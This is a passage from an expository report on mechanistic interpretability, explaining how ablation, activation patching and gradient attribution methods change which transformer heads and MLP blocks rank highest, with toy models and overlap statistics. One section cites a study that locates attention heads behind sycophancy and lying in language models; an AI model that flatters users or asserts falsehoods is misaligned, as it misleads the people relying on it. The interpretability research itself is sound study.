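# How the choice of attribution method changes which transformer components rank as most important

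## Ranking a model's components and comparing two rankings

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. With language models, they often start by picking a behaviour and scoring every part of the model by how much it contributes to that behaviour. They then sort the parts by score and study the few at the top. Some scoring methods replace a part's output and measure what changes, while others use gradients to estimate that change. The methods do not always rank the same parts highest, so the choice of method can change which parts researchers describe as the model's mechanism for the behaviour.

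### Heads, MLP blocks and the residual stream

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, also called a feedforward network. The attention block consists of several attention heads running in parallel. Each head moves information between tokens by computing a weight for the current token and each earlier one, then adding a weighted mixture of information from those tokens to the current token's vector. The MLP block processes each token's vector separately, multiplying it by a matrix, applying a nonlinear function, and multiplying the result by a second matrix. In this report, a "component" is either a single attention head or a whole MLP block.

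No component overwrites the vector. Each one adds its output to a running total, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named the residual stream and described as a communication channel between layers. The usual textbook account of attention obscures this, because it joins the heads' results end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the operation equals a plain sum of separate head outputs. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, carry the sum through to the end of the model. Leaving aside a normalisation step that rescales the vector,

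logits = (token embedding + all head outputs + all MLP outputs) × unembedding matrix

where the logits are the raw scores, one for each possible next token, that the model converts into probabilities.

Because a component's contribution is one term in a sum, a researcher can replace it with another vector of the same size and run the rest of the model as usual. The later layers then compute from the altered residual stream, so the measured effect includes both the component's direct effect on the logits and its indirect effect through later components.

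The ranked lists are fairly short. GPT-2 small, an old model still used in much of this research, has 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers) and 12 MLP blocks. The models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) range from 234 components (Gemma 2 2B) to 1,188 (Qwen3 4B).

### Two prompts and one number

A component's score is relative to a behaviour, and the standard example is indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

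The clean input is a prompt that produces the behaviour, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The corrupted input differs as little as possible but calls for a different answer. Here, changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes the right answer "John". The two prompts have the same grammar, length and opening clause. If a component's output raises the probability of names in general, it will be much the same on both prompts, and swapping one output for the other will have little effect. Only components whose output depends on which name is repeated should score highly.

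The choice of partner prompt therefore determines what the scores measure. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several corruptions of an IOI sentence and what each one traces. Swapping the roles of the two names picks out components that carry the value or the position of the indirect object. Also reversing the names' order keeps the indirect object in the same position, so only its value differs. Replacing all the names with new ones picks out every component relevant to the task.

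Researchers also need a metric, the number whose change they measure. For IOI it is usually the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 examples and gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 means the model gives the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one.

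Heimersheim and Nanda argue against using the probability of "Mary" instead of the logit difference, because components add to logits and probability distorts their contributions. A component that raises a logit by 2 may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference also cancels any effect that raises both names' logits equally. But a corrupted run typically gives the wrong name a much higher logit, so an intervention that merely damages the model can lower that logit and look like a recovery of the right answer.

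Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put the logit difference on a common scale:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the difference between "Mary" and "John" is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. If inserting one head's clean output into the corrupted run raises the difference from −3 to −1.5, that head recovers 1.5 of the 6-point gap and scores 0.25. A score of 0 means no recovery, and 1 means full recovery. Repeating this for each head and averaging over several hundred prompt pairs gives one score per head.

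### From scores to a top-k set

Sorting those numbers gives a ranking, and keeping the first k gives a top-k set. Some authors fix k as a count and others as a percentage of all components. Zhang and Nanda instead counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean, which lets the size of the set vary. Several choices in this process can each change the set, even when the scoring method stays the same.

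One choice in ranking components is whether to keep the sign of each score or use its absolute value. Wang and colleagues found two heads, in layers 10 and 11, that push against the right answer, so replacing their output raises the logit difference. They called these negative name mover heads. The two heads belong at the bottom of a signed ranking of the 144 heads, but near the top of a ranking by absolute value. Either ranking is valid, depending on whether the aim is to find the components that support the behaviour or all those that affect it. The choice of metric also affects whether these heads are detected. With the same corrupted prompts and the same cut-off, Zhang and Nanda detected both using the logit difference but only one using probability.

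Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) describe how the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark uses both conventions. It ranks by signed score when the goal is to recover as much performance as possible, and by absolute score when the goal is to match the full model's behaviour, including its faults. Their paper, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, also reports that 9.1% of the edges (connections between components) with non-negligible scores in GPT-2 on IOI changed sign from one data sample to another.

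The ranking can also depend on whether scores are averaged over prompts before or after taking absolute values. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) describes the common practice of averaging each score over all prompts, then keeping the largest absolute values. A component that scores +4 on half the prompts and −4 on the other half averages to zero and is dropped, although it mattered on every prompt. Taking absolute values before averaging would keep it.

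Li and Subramani first take the top K per cent of components on each of 1,000 prompts, then keep the components that appear in at least P per cent of those sets. The component with scores of +4 and −4 is kept if the selection uses absolute values. A component with a very large effect on a fifth of the prompts and none on the rest might have the highest average score, but it is dropped if P is above 20.

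In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured how much cancellation changes which edges rank highest. They scored the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI with one gradient method, then combined the scores in two ways, either taking absolute values at every token position before summing or summing over positions first so that opposite signs could cancel. The two top-1% sets differed in 17.1% of their members. When the researchers kept the way of combining fixed and changed only the data, the sets differed by 3.9%, so most of the disagreement came from how the scores were combined. Any comparison of two scoring methods needs such a control, because the top-ranked set varies somewhat with the data alone.

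A ranking also depends on the mix of prompts. Wu and colleagues extracted a separate edge set for each of 1,000 prompts on a subject–verb agreement task in GPT-2 small. The prompts fell into two groups according to their sentence template. The edge sets overlapped substantially within each group and almost not at all between groups. Averaging over both templates therefore produces a list that differs from the list for either template.

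Tied scores can make two rankings appear to agree more than they do. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared the top ten heads of two versions of a small transformer trained to predict steps in formal proofs. The overlap was high when they used a fixed rule to choose among tied heads, but it fell sharply when they chose at random. Much of the apparent agreement had come from the fixed rule, which picked the same heads in both models for reasons unrelated to what the heads do.

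### Measuring agreement

There are broadly two ways to compare rankings from two methods or two behaviours: over the whole list, or only at the top.

Rank correlation (Spearman's rho) takes in the whole list. For N components without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (N(N² − 1))

It is 1 for identical orderings, close to 0 for unrelated ones, and −1 for reversed ones.

The other measures use only the two top-k sets. If the sets share m components, the shared fraction is m/k. The Jaccard overlap is the size of the intersection divided by the size of the union, or m/(2k − m). It is lower than the shared fraction unless the sets are identical or have no members in common. For example, two sets that share half their members have a Jaccard overlap of one third. Chance overlap is the average number of members shared by two random sets of size k drawn from N components, which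 is k²/N.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) ranks the 208 attention heads of Gemma-2-2B-IT for two behaviours, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and what Pandey calls factual lying, which contrasts true with false statements. Each head's score is the size of the difference between its average outputs under two conditions, so the scores are unsigned and the outputs are averaged before the difference is taken. With k = 15, two random sets of heads would share 15²/208, or about 1.08 heads, on average. The top 15 heads for the two behaviours share 13, which gives a shared fraction of 13/15, or 0.87, and a Jaccard overlap of 13/17, or 0.76.

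An overlap of 13 is twelve times the chance figure, too large to plausibly attribute to luck. The size of the intersection of two random sets follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, and the probability of sharing 13 or more is below 10⁻¹⁵. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) applies the same test to the top ten heads of base and instruction-tuned models. In that case, the 95th percentile of Jaccard overlap for random sets is only about 0.05, equivalent to one shared head.

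Two rankings can easily overlap more than chance predicts, because important heads may cluster in certain layers whatever the task, and some components may matter for nearly everything. Pandey controls for the clustering with a stricter test that shuffles heads only within their own layer, and the Gemma overlap still exceeds chance. But comparisons with unrelated sentiment and topic tasks also gave four to seven times the overlap expected by chance. For a claim about two particular behaviours, overlap with an unrelated task is therefore a better baseline than overlap between random sets.

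The overlap expected by chance also grows with k, so a reported overlap is nearly meaningless without k and N. Two random sets that each contain 10% of the components have an expected shared fraction of 0.10 and a Jaccard overlap of about 0.05. At 30%, these values rise to 0.30 and about 0.18.

Whole-list correlation and top-set overlap can disagree sharply. If the first 15 heads in a ranking of 208 swap places with the next 15 and the other 178 stay where they are, the old and new top-15 sets share no heads. Thirty heads have each moved 15 places, so the squared differences add up to 6,750 and rho is still 0.995. If instead the top 15 stay in place and everything below them is shuffled, the shared fraction is 1 but rho drops to around 0.20. The table lists these invented cases beside three comparisons from Pandey, two of which involve instructed lying, where the prompt tells the model to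 assert something false.

| Comparison | N | k | Shared | Chance overlap | Shared fraction | Jaccard overlap | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy and factual lying, Gemma-2-2B-IT | 208 | 15 | 13 | 1.08 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Sycophancy and instructed lying, Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 34 | 25 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Sycophancy and instructed lying, Phi-4 | 1,600 | 40 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.89 |
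| Invented: first 15 exchanged with next 15 | 208 | 15 | 0 | 1.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.995 |
| Invented: top 15 kept, the rest shuffled | 208 | 15 | 15 | 1.08 | 1 | 1 | about 0.20 |

The rank correlation between the two behaviours is almost the same in Qwen3-8B and Phi-4, but the behaviours share about three quarters of their top heads in Qwen3-8B and a quarter in Phi-4. This is because 1,560 of Phi-4's 1,600 heads lie below the cut-off, and they largely determine the correlation. If two methods agree on which heads are unimportant, their rankings will correlate well even if they disagree about the few heads that a researcher would go on to study. Some papers add a measure that covers the whole list but gives more weight to the top. *Rewired or Gated?*, for example, reports rank-biased overlap alongside Jaccard.

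Li and Subramani scored components with two gradient-based methods and compared the resulting sets. For the same task, the two methods' sets had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23. For two different tasks under one of the methods, the average was 0.56. Changing the method therefore altered the set more than changing the task did. High overlap between two behaviours might reflect components that the model uses for both, or it might come from a method that gives the same components high scores whatever the task. If the top set depends on the scoring method, it is unclear what it means to say that two behaviours share components.

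## What replacing a component's output measures

To find out what a component contributes on a prompt, a researcher runs the model once normally and once with the component's output set to some other value, then subtracts:

effect of c = m(x) − m(x with c's output set to v)

Here m is the metric, x is the prompt and v is the replacement value. On a clean prompt, a positive effect means the component's output helped the right answer. Each score takes an extra run of the model, so scoring all 156 components of GPT-2 small takes 156 extra runs per prompt.

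The formula does not specify v. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so any ablation has to replace the output with some value. Even removing the component amounts to adding a vector of zeros to the residual stream. Researchers mostly use zeros, the component's average output, its output on a random input, or its output on the paired corrupted prompt.

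### What each replacement deletes and keeps

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in models trained to reason, splits a component's output into an average part and a part specific to the prompt:

c(x) = μ + δ(x)

where μ is the average over some reference set of prompts and δ(x) is the deviation from it on prompt x. The same split works for all four replacements. In the table, r is a randomly drawn prompt and p is the corrupted partner of x.

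| Replacement | New output | Change in the output | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −μ − δ(x) | Nothing |
| Mean ablation | μ | −δ(x) | Whatever is constant over the reference set |
| Resample ablation | c(r) | δ(r) − δ(x) | The constant part, with information about r added |
| Activation patching | c(p) | δ(p) − δ(x) | Whatever the component writes on both x and p |

Zero ablation deletes everything the component writes. The size of the resulting change in the residual stream depends heavily on μ, the component's mean output. If a head writes nearly the same large vector on every prompt, zeroing it gives the later layers inputs unlike any they were trained on.

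Mean ablation removes only the part of a component's output that varies across the reference set. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, count this as an advantage because generic work such as processing grammar stays in place. But what counts as generic depends on the reference set. If every prompt in the set is an IOI sentence, a signal that the next word should be a name is constant and survives. The same signal varies over general text, so replacing the output with an average over general text removes most of it. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts in which all three names are different. Li and Subramani averaged over the task's corrupted prompts when they checked their results with mean ablation. The researcher also has to decide whether to average separately at each token position or over all positions together.

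The mean has a smaller average squared distance from the component's real outputs than any other fixed vector, but the component may never produce it. For example, if a head writes one of two very different vectors depending on the prompt, the mean lies between them and equals neither.

Resample ablation always inserts a real output, but the average squared distance from the original output is exactly twice that of mean ablation, because the change includes the random prompt's deviation from the mean as well as the loss of the original prompt's deviation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement can damage performance. Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt, and spoofing is the insertion of information that belongs to a different prompt or conflicts with the rest of the residual stream. Resample ablation does both, so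 a high score can come from either.

Activation patching changes much less, because the two prompts are nearly identical. Li and Janson call it a partial ablation because the replacement still depends on the prompt and can preserve information about it. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it partly because it tends to keep the model closer to its usual activations than zero or mean ablation does.

Even a closer replacement can leave the network in an abnormal state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Patching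 one component similarly combines one prompt's output for that component with another prompt's outputs for the rest. Grant and colleagues argue that such a departure is harmless if later layers are insensitive to it, and misleading if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave dormant. The dormant pathway can also produce the expected answer, so a normal-looking final answer doesn't rule out the misleading case.

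Papers also use the term "resample ablation" differently, so two papers that report it may have measured different things. Li and Janson use it to mean inserting the output from an independently drawn prompt. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) draws both the prompt and the token position at random. Heimersheim and Nanda, like Li and Subramani, use the term for inserting the paired corrupted output into a clean run, and Miller and colleagues use it interchangeably with "activation patching". Here it always means inserting a randomly drawn output.

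The choice of replacement prompt can change a ranking. Suppose a head's output depends on whether the sentence is set in a shop or an office, and slightly shifts the model's preference between the two names. The clean and corrupted prompts share a setting, so the head scores zero under activation patching. A random prompt often has a different setting, which gives the head a positive or negative score unrelated to which name is repeated.

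### A small model in which every component can come first

An invented model with three components shows how these differences change a ranking. Each component writes a single number, and

metric = A + B + 4 · min(C, 1)

where min(C, 1) is the smaller of C and 1. C works like a switch. Raising it from 0 to 1 adds 4 to the metric, and raising it further adds nothing. On clean prompts A, B and C are 5, 3 and 4, so the metric is 5 + 3 + 4 = 12. On corrupted prompts they are 5, 1 and 0, and the metric is 6. The two types of prompt are equally common, which makes the averages 5, 2 and 2. The last four columns of the table give each component's effect on a clean prompt.

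| Component | Clean | Corrupted | Average | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Resample ablation (expected) | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

A comes first under zero ablation, B under mean ablation, and C under both resample ablation and activation patching.

Component A outputs 5 on every prompt. Zeroing it lowers the metric by 5, more than zeroing either of the other components does. The other three methods replace 5 with 5, so the metric doesn't change and A scores 0.

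B enters the metric directly, so its score is always the distance between its clean value and the value that replaces it. That distance is 3 when the replacement is zero, 1 when it is the average and 2 when it is the corrupted value. Resampling draws a clean prompt half the time, which changes nothing, and a corrupted prompt half the time, which changes the metric by 2, so the expected score is 1.

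C distinguishes the two types of prompt more strongly than any other component, but mean ablation gives it a score of 0. C's average value is 2, which no prompt produces, and 2 is still high enough to keep the switch on, so the metric stays at 12. The gradient at C's clean value is also zero, because the metric is flat there. Activation patching sets C to 0, which turns the switch off and lowers the metric by 4. Resample ablation turns the switch off only half the time, so its expected score is 2. Each draw gives either 0 or 4, so a researcher who uses one random prompt per clean prompt needs many clean prompts to get a stable average.

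The mean-ablation ranking also depends on the reference set. If only one prompt in ten is clean, the averages for B and C fall to 1.2 and 0.4. B now scores 1.8 and C scores 4 − 1.6 = 2.4, so C overtakes B even though the model and the prompt under study are unchanged. Averaging over corrupted prompts alone gives scores of 0, 2 and 4, the same as activation patching. A description of mean ablation is therefore incomplete without the set of prompts used to compute the mean.

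### The two directions of patching

All the scores above come from running the clean prompt and putting something else into it. Zhang and Nanda's recovery score goes the other way, from clean into corrupted. Before the division that puts it on a common scale, it is

recovery from c = m(p with c's output set to c(x)) − m(p)

Heimersheim and Nanda call patching corrupted activations into a clean run "noising" and patching clean activations into a corrupted run "denoising". Noising tests whether a component's clean output is necessary for the behaviour when everything else is intact, while denoising tests whether that output is sufficient to restore the behaviour when everything else is corrupted.

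In the three-component model, both directions of patching give the same scores because the metric is a sum of separate terms. Inserting the clean values of A, B and C one at a time into the corrupted run raises the metric by 0, 2 and 4, matching the earlier scores. The two directions give different scores when the effect of one component depends on another.

Suppose two components, x and y, both equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the metric is 4 · max(x, y). Noising patches a corrupted 0 into one component on the clean run. The other component is still 1, so the metric stays at 4, and the measured effect is 0 for both x and y. Denoising patches a clean 1 into one component on the corrupted run, which raises the metric from 0 to 4 whichever component is patched.

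With a metric of 4 · min(x, y), the model needs both components. Noising corrupts one component on the clean run. Corrupting either one lowers the metric from 4 to 0, so both components appear important. Denoising restores one component on the corrupted run, but the metric stays at 0 because the other component is still at 0, so neither appears important.

Zero, mean and resample ablation normally start from the clean run, so they can miss redundant components, just as noising can. For example, if an output is the larger of x and y, and both are 1 on the clean run, changing x to 0 leaves the output at 1, whether ablation or noising made the change.

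Heimersheim and Nanda describe these two cases as OR and AND gates. They suggest that backup heads, which take over when another head fails, resemble an OR gate, and that a later head that relies on an earlier head's output resembles an AND gate. They also explain why denoising can single out late components. Suppose a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an early head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a later neuron that reads the combination. Noising finds the word embeddings, the head and the neuron, but denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean output already incorporates everything the earlier parts contributed.

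Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two scores differ by an exact amount:

noising score = denoising score + interaction

The interaction measures how much a component's effect depends on whether the rest of the model is processing the clean or the corrupted prompt. For the two-component examples, together with a purely additive one, the values are:

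| Metric | Noising score of each component | Denoising score of each component | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 · max(x, y) | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 4 · min(x, y) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2x + 2y | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how much the component's output changes between the two prompts, how much the rest of the residual stream changes, and how sharply the later computation curves. Similar prompts should therefore give similar rankings in both patching directions, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this when they ranked attention heads by full patching. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the directions was 0.996 on subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ by one word, and 0.919 on IOI with the two names swapped. With three unrelated names in the corrupted IOI prompt, the correlation fell to 0.509 in GPT-2 small and was 0.15 in GPT-2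 medium.

The disagreement affects heads that researchers regard as central. Name mover heads copy the right name to the output. One of them, L9H9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), has the highest denoising score of all 144 heads, 2.575, but its noising score of 0.294 ranks twelfth. Four backup heads rank between 4th and 12th under denoising but between 15th and 128th under noising. Denoising can also rank important heads too low. Nine heads that detect the repeated name, or pass on information used in detecting it, all rank in the top 26 under noising, but only one of them does under denoising. These nine heads' outputs matter mainly when other heads also carry clean information.

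A negative interaction does not always indicate redundancy. To test for this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the name movers as a group and scored the four backup heads again. Three of the four scores changed by at most 0.02, so those heads were not simply substituting for the name movers.

Most circuit studies use noising, so they tend to miss redundant parts. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose running both noising and denoising and comparing the sets of edges they find. They classify an edge found only by noising as part of an AND gate, an edge found only by denoising as part of an OR gate, and an edge found by both as additive. The two directions need comparable cut-offs, because if one set is too large, some additive edges will appear only in that set and be misclassified as part of a gate.

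### Is zero an arbitrary baseline?

Li and Subramani use zero ablation for their main experiments but concede that zero is "an arbitrary value to the model". Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation for the same reason.

GPT-2's attention heads illustrate the objection. Each head has a bias that adds the same vector to its output on every prompt, since the attention weights always sum to 1. Moving that vector into the bias shared by all heads in the layer would leave the model's outputs unchanged on every input. But zeroing the head removes the vector only in the original version, so the head's zero-ablation score can differ between two versions that compute the same function. The other three replacements give the same score in both versions. In the three-component model, moving A's constant 5 from the component to the formula for the metric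 would move A from the top of the zero-ablation ranking to the bottom.

Without A's output, the clean metric would fall by 5, from 12 to 7, but three of the four methods give A a score of 0. A researcher who relies on those three would not learn from them that the model depends on A.

Real models depend on constants of this kind. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that in LLaMA2-7B a few numbers in the residual stream, at most four out of about 40,000 at a given layer, are thousands of times larger than the typical value and barely change with the input. Setting these numbers to zero at the layer where they first appear raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from 5.47 to infinity and cut its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their means instead left perplexity at 5.47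 and accuracy at 68.94%. These are single numbers rather than whole component outputs, but the same reasoning applies to any component that writes them.

Models don't always depend on their large constant activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on many more models. Zeroing these activations raised perplexity from 7.26 to more than 18,000 in LLaMA-3.2-3B, but only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4. Setting them to their means left perplexity unchanged in both models, so mean replacement did not reveal this difference.

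Zero ablation's sensitivity to constants is a drawback when researchers compare behaviours. A component whose removal damages the model's predictions in general is likely to rank near the top for every task, which increases the overlap between the top-ranked components of any two tasks. Mean ablation and activation patching discount such components, so they are better for finding the components specific to a behaviour and worse for finding all the components it requires.

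*Thinking Sparks!* defends zero ablation on practical grounds. Mean ablation works well only with a reference set of prompts that match in structure and token position, which is feasible for IOI sentences but hard for open-ended mathematics problems. In a pilot with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, mean ablation of five heads identified as important for reasoning lowered the score on a mathematics benchmark from about 60 to about 50. Mean ablation of five heads identified in the base model did the same, so the test did not distinguish the two groups. The paper therefore uses zero ablation to test the effect of switching off a group of heads completely, and treats a large drop only as evidence that the model needs those heads. This use is defensible, but one pilot with two groups of five heads is weak evidence that mean ablation is uninformative for such tasks.

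*Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) uses the disagreement between methods as a measurement. They score each part of the model once by zeroing its output and once by swapping in its output from another prompt, then subtract one score from the other. If swapping does more damage, they conclude that the part carries information about the task. If zeroing does more damage, they conclude that later computation needs the part to be present, whatever information it carries. On factual recall in GPT-2 small, the first MLP block ranks 9th of 24 under zero ablation (counting each layer's attention heads as one part) and 1st by the swap-based score. Some of that difference may be what Li and Janson call spoofing, since a swapped output can feed false information to later layers as well as remove the original information.

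Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces the output with the constant that harms the model's predictions least on average. Any constant removes all the information the output carried about the prompt, so they attribute damage beyond this minimum to spoofing. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the median component's effect under optimal ablation was 11.1% of its effect under zero ablation, which suggests that most of the zero-ablation effect there isn't due to lost information about the prompt. In the three-component model, if harm is measured as squared error in the metric, the best constant for C is 0.5. That leaves the switch half on, and C scores 2 on a clean prompt instead of the 0 it gets from mean ablation. The best constant for A is 5, so A still scores 0.

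## What gradient scores estimate, and where they go wrong

Gradient methods score all components at once instead of running the model separately for each one. They measure how steeply the metric changes in response to small changes in each component's output, then assume this rate holds all the way to the replacement value. When that assumption is badly wrong, an important component can get a score of zero or several times its real effect.

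### The first-order estimate

Take one prompt x and treat the metric as a function of a single component's output, with the later layers computing as usual. Close to the component's real output c(x), a straight line approximates this function:

m(x with c's output set to v) ≈ m(x) + g · (v − c(x))

Here g is the gradient, which lists the metric's slope with respect to each number in the output. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. This is a first-order Taylor expansion, and putting it into the definition of a replacement effect gives

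estimated effect of c = g · (c(x) − v)

The formula still contains the replacement value v, so each kind of replacement has its own gradient score. In the table, μ is the component's average output, r is a random prompt, and p is the corrupted prompt paired with x.

| Replacement value | Gradient score | Effect it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | g · c(x), or gradient-times-activation | Zero ablation |
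| μ | g · (c(x) − μ) | Mean ablation |
| c(r) | g · (c(x) − c(r)) | Resample ablation |
| c(p) | g · (c(x) − c(p)), or attribution patching | Activation patching |

With the same gradient, gradient-times-activation and attribution patching differ by exactly g · c(p). A head that writes the same vector on both prompts scores zero under attribution patching but can rank first under gradient-times-activation. This disagreement comes entirely from the baseline and would remain even if both estimates were perfect. Like zero ablation, gradient-times-activation is also sensitive to where a model stores its constants, such as the biases of GPT-2's heads.

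Gradient scores don't distinguish mean ablation from resample ablation averaged over many random prompts. The formula is linear in v, so both give the same estimate. The actual effects can differ, as they do for component C in the small model of the previous section.

Papers sometimes use the same name for different gradient scores. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) note that attribution patching has essentially the same formula as an older method for scoring input tokens, which they call "baselined gradient × input". Some papers call the form that subtracts a baseline "input times gradient", a name that elsewhere means the plain product with nothing subtracted. Readers have to check the formula to know which baseline a paper used.

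The term "attribution patching" also covers two different gradients. *Attribution Patching*, the post by Nanda that introduced the name, uses the gradient on the corrupted run and so estimates denoising. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses the gradient on the clean run and so estimates noising. Both multiply the gradient by the same difference in outputs, but the two gradients can be very different.

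Gradient scores are attractive because they are fast to compute. Attribution patching takes two forward passes, one on each prompt, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients for all components at once. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes. Gradient-times-activation doesn't need the corrupted run, so it takes the equivalent of about three. Full patching of GPT-2 small takes 156. For GPT-2 XL, Nanda estimates a 30,000-fold reduction in compute when each of the 1,200 heads is scored separately at each position of a 100-token prompt. The reduction is even larger for single neurons because there are so many. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt.

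Whole heads and MLP blocks are few enough that full patching is often practical, so gradients save less computation there. Replacing a larger part of the network also tends to cause a larger change, which makes the linear approximation less reliable. Nanda found the approximation good for head outputs but poor for the whole residual stream and for GPT-2 small's first MLP block. That block seems to act as an extension of the token embeddings. Embeddings represent discrete tokens, so there is little reason to expect the model to respond linearly between two of them.

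Nanda and Kramár et al. both recommend gradient scores mainly as a filter. Scoring every component this way takes little compute, and the top-ranked ones can then be patched to measure their real effects. Patching exposes components that scored too high, but those that scored too low are never patched, so Kramár et al. concentrate on important components that gradients miss. A study that reports the gradient ranking without patching has no safeguard against either error.

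### Gradient scores for the three-component model

The small model's metric is A + B + 4 · min(C, 1). On the clean prompt, A = 5, B = 3 and C = 4, and on the corrupted prompt, A = 5, B = 1 and C = 0. The slope with respect to A and B is 1 everywhere. The slope with respect to C is 0 on the clean prompt, where min(C, 1) has already reached its maximum, and 4 on the corrupted prompt, where raising C still increases it.

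| Gradient score | A, B, C | Effect it estimates | True A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-activation, clean run | 5, 3, 0 | Zero ablation | 5, 3, 4 |
| Gradient times distance from the average, clean run | 0, 1, 0 | Mean ablation | 0, 1, 0 |
| Gradient times distance from a random output, clean run (expected) | 0, 1, 0 | Resample ablation (expected) | 0, 1, 2 |
| Attribution patching, clean-run gradient | 0, 2, 0 | Activation patching, noising | 0, 2, 4 |
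| Attribution patching, corrupted-run gradient | 0, 2, 16 | Activation patching, denoising | 0, 2, 4 |
| Integrated gradients along each component's own activation | 0, 2, 4 | Activation patching | 0, 2, 4 |

Every estimate for A and B is exact because the metric is linear in both. A's scores of 5 and 0 differ only because the baselines differ. All the errors are in the estimates for C. The clean-run gradient gives it 0, and the corrupted-run gradient gives it 4 × 4 = 16 because it doesn't account for the switch adding nothing more to the metric once it is fully on.

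Attribution patching therefore ranks C first or joint last, depending on which run supplies the gradient, although full patching gives C a score of 4 in both directions. Two attribution-patching rankings may disagree only because their gradients come from different runs, even if patching has the same effect on the model in both directions.

### Saturated softmaxes and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues described two ways in which attribution patching misses important parts of a transformer. One resembles the flat region of C and occurs when the softmax function in an attention head is saturated. The head scores each earlier token by comparing its key vector with the current token's query vector, and the softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The softmax is saturated when one token has nearly all the weight, so that small changes in its score hardly change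 the weights.

Suppose a head attends to two tokens, and the first token's score is 8 points above the second's on the clean prompt and 8 points below it on the corrupted one. The first token's attention weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.0003. The slope at the clean prompt is only about 0.0003 per point, so the gradient predicts a fall of about 0.005 over the 16-point change. The real fall is nearly 200 times larger. In Pythia-12B, many of the worst misses were queries and keys whose replacement changed the attention weights a lot.

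Their first correction recomputes the attention weights exactly with the corrupted query or key, then multiplies the change in those weights by the gradient with respect to them. This removes the error from the softmax, leaving a linear approximation only for the computation after it. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

The correction applies when a researcher ranks the queries and keys themselves, or scores the connections that lead into them. It does not directly fix a ranking of whole heads by their outputs. An early head may matter because it changes where a later head attends, and the gradient at the early head's output still passes back through the later head's softmax.

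The other failure is cancellation. A component can affect the metric both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the only error is a 10% overestimate of the indirect effect's size, giving −9.9, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

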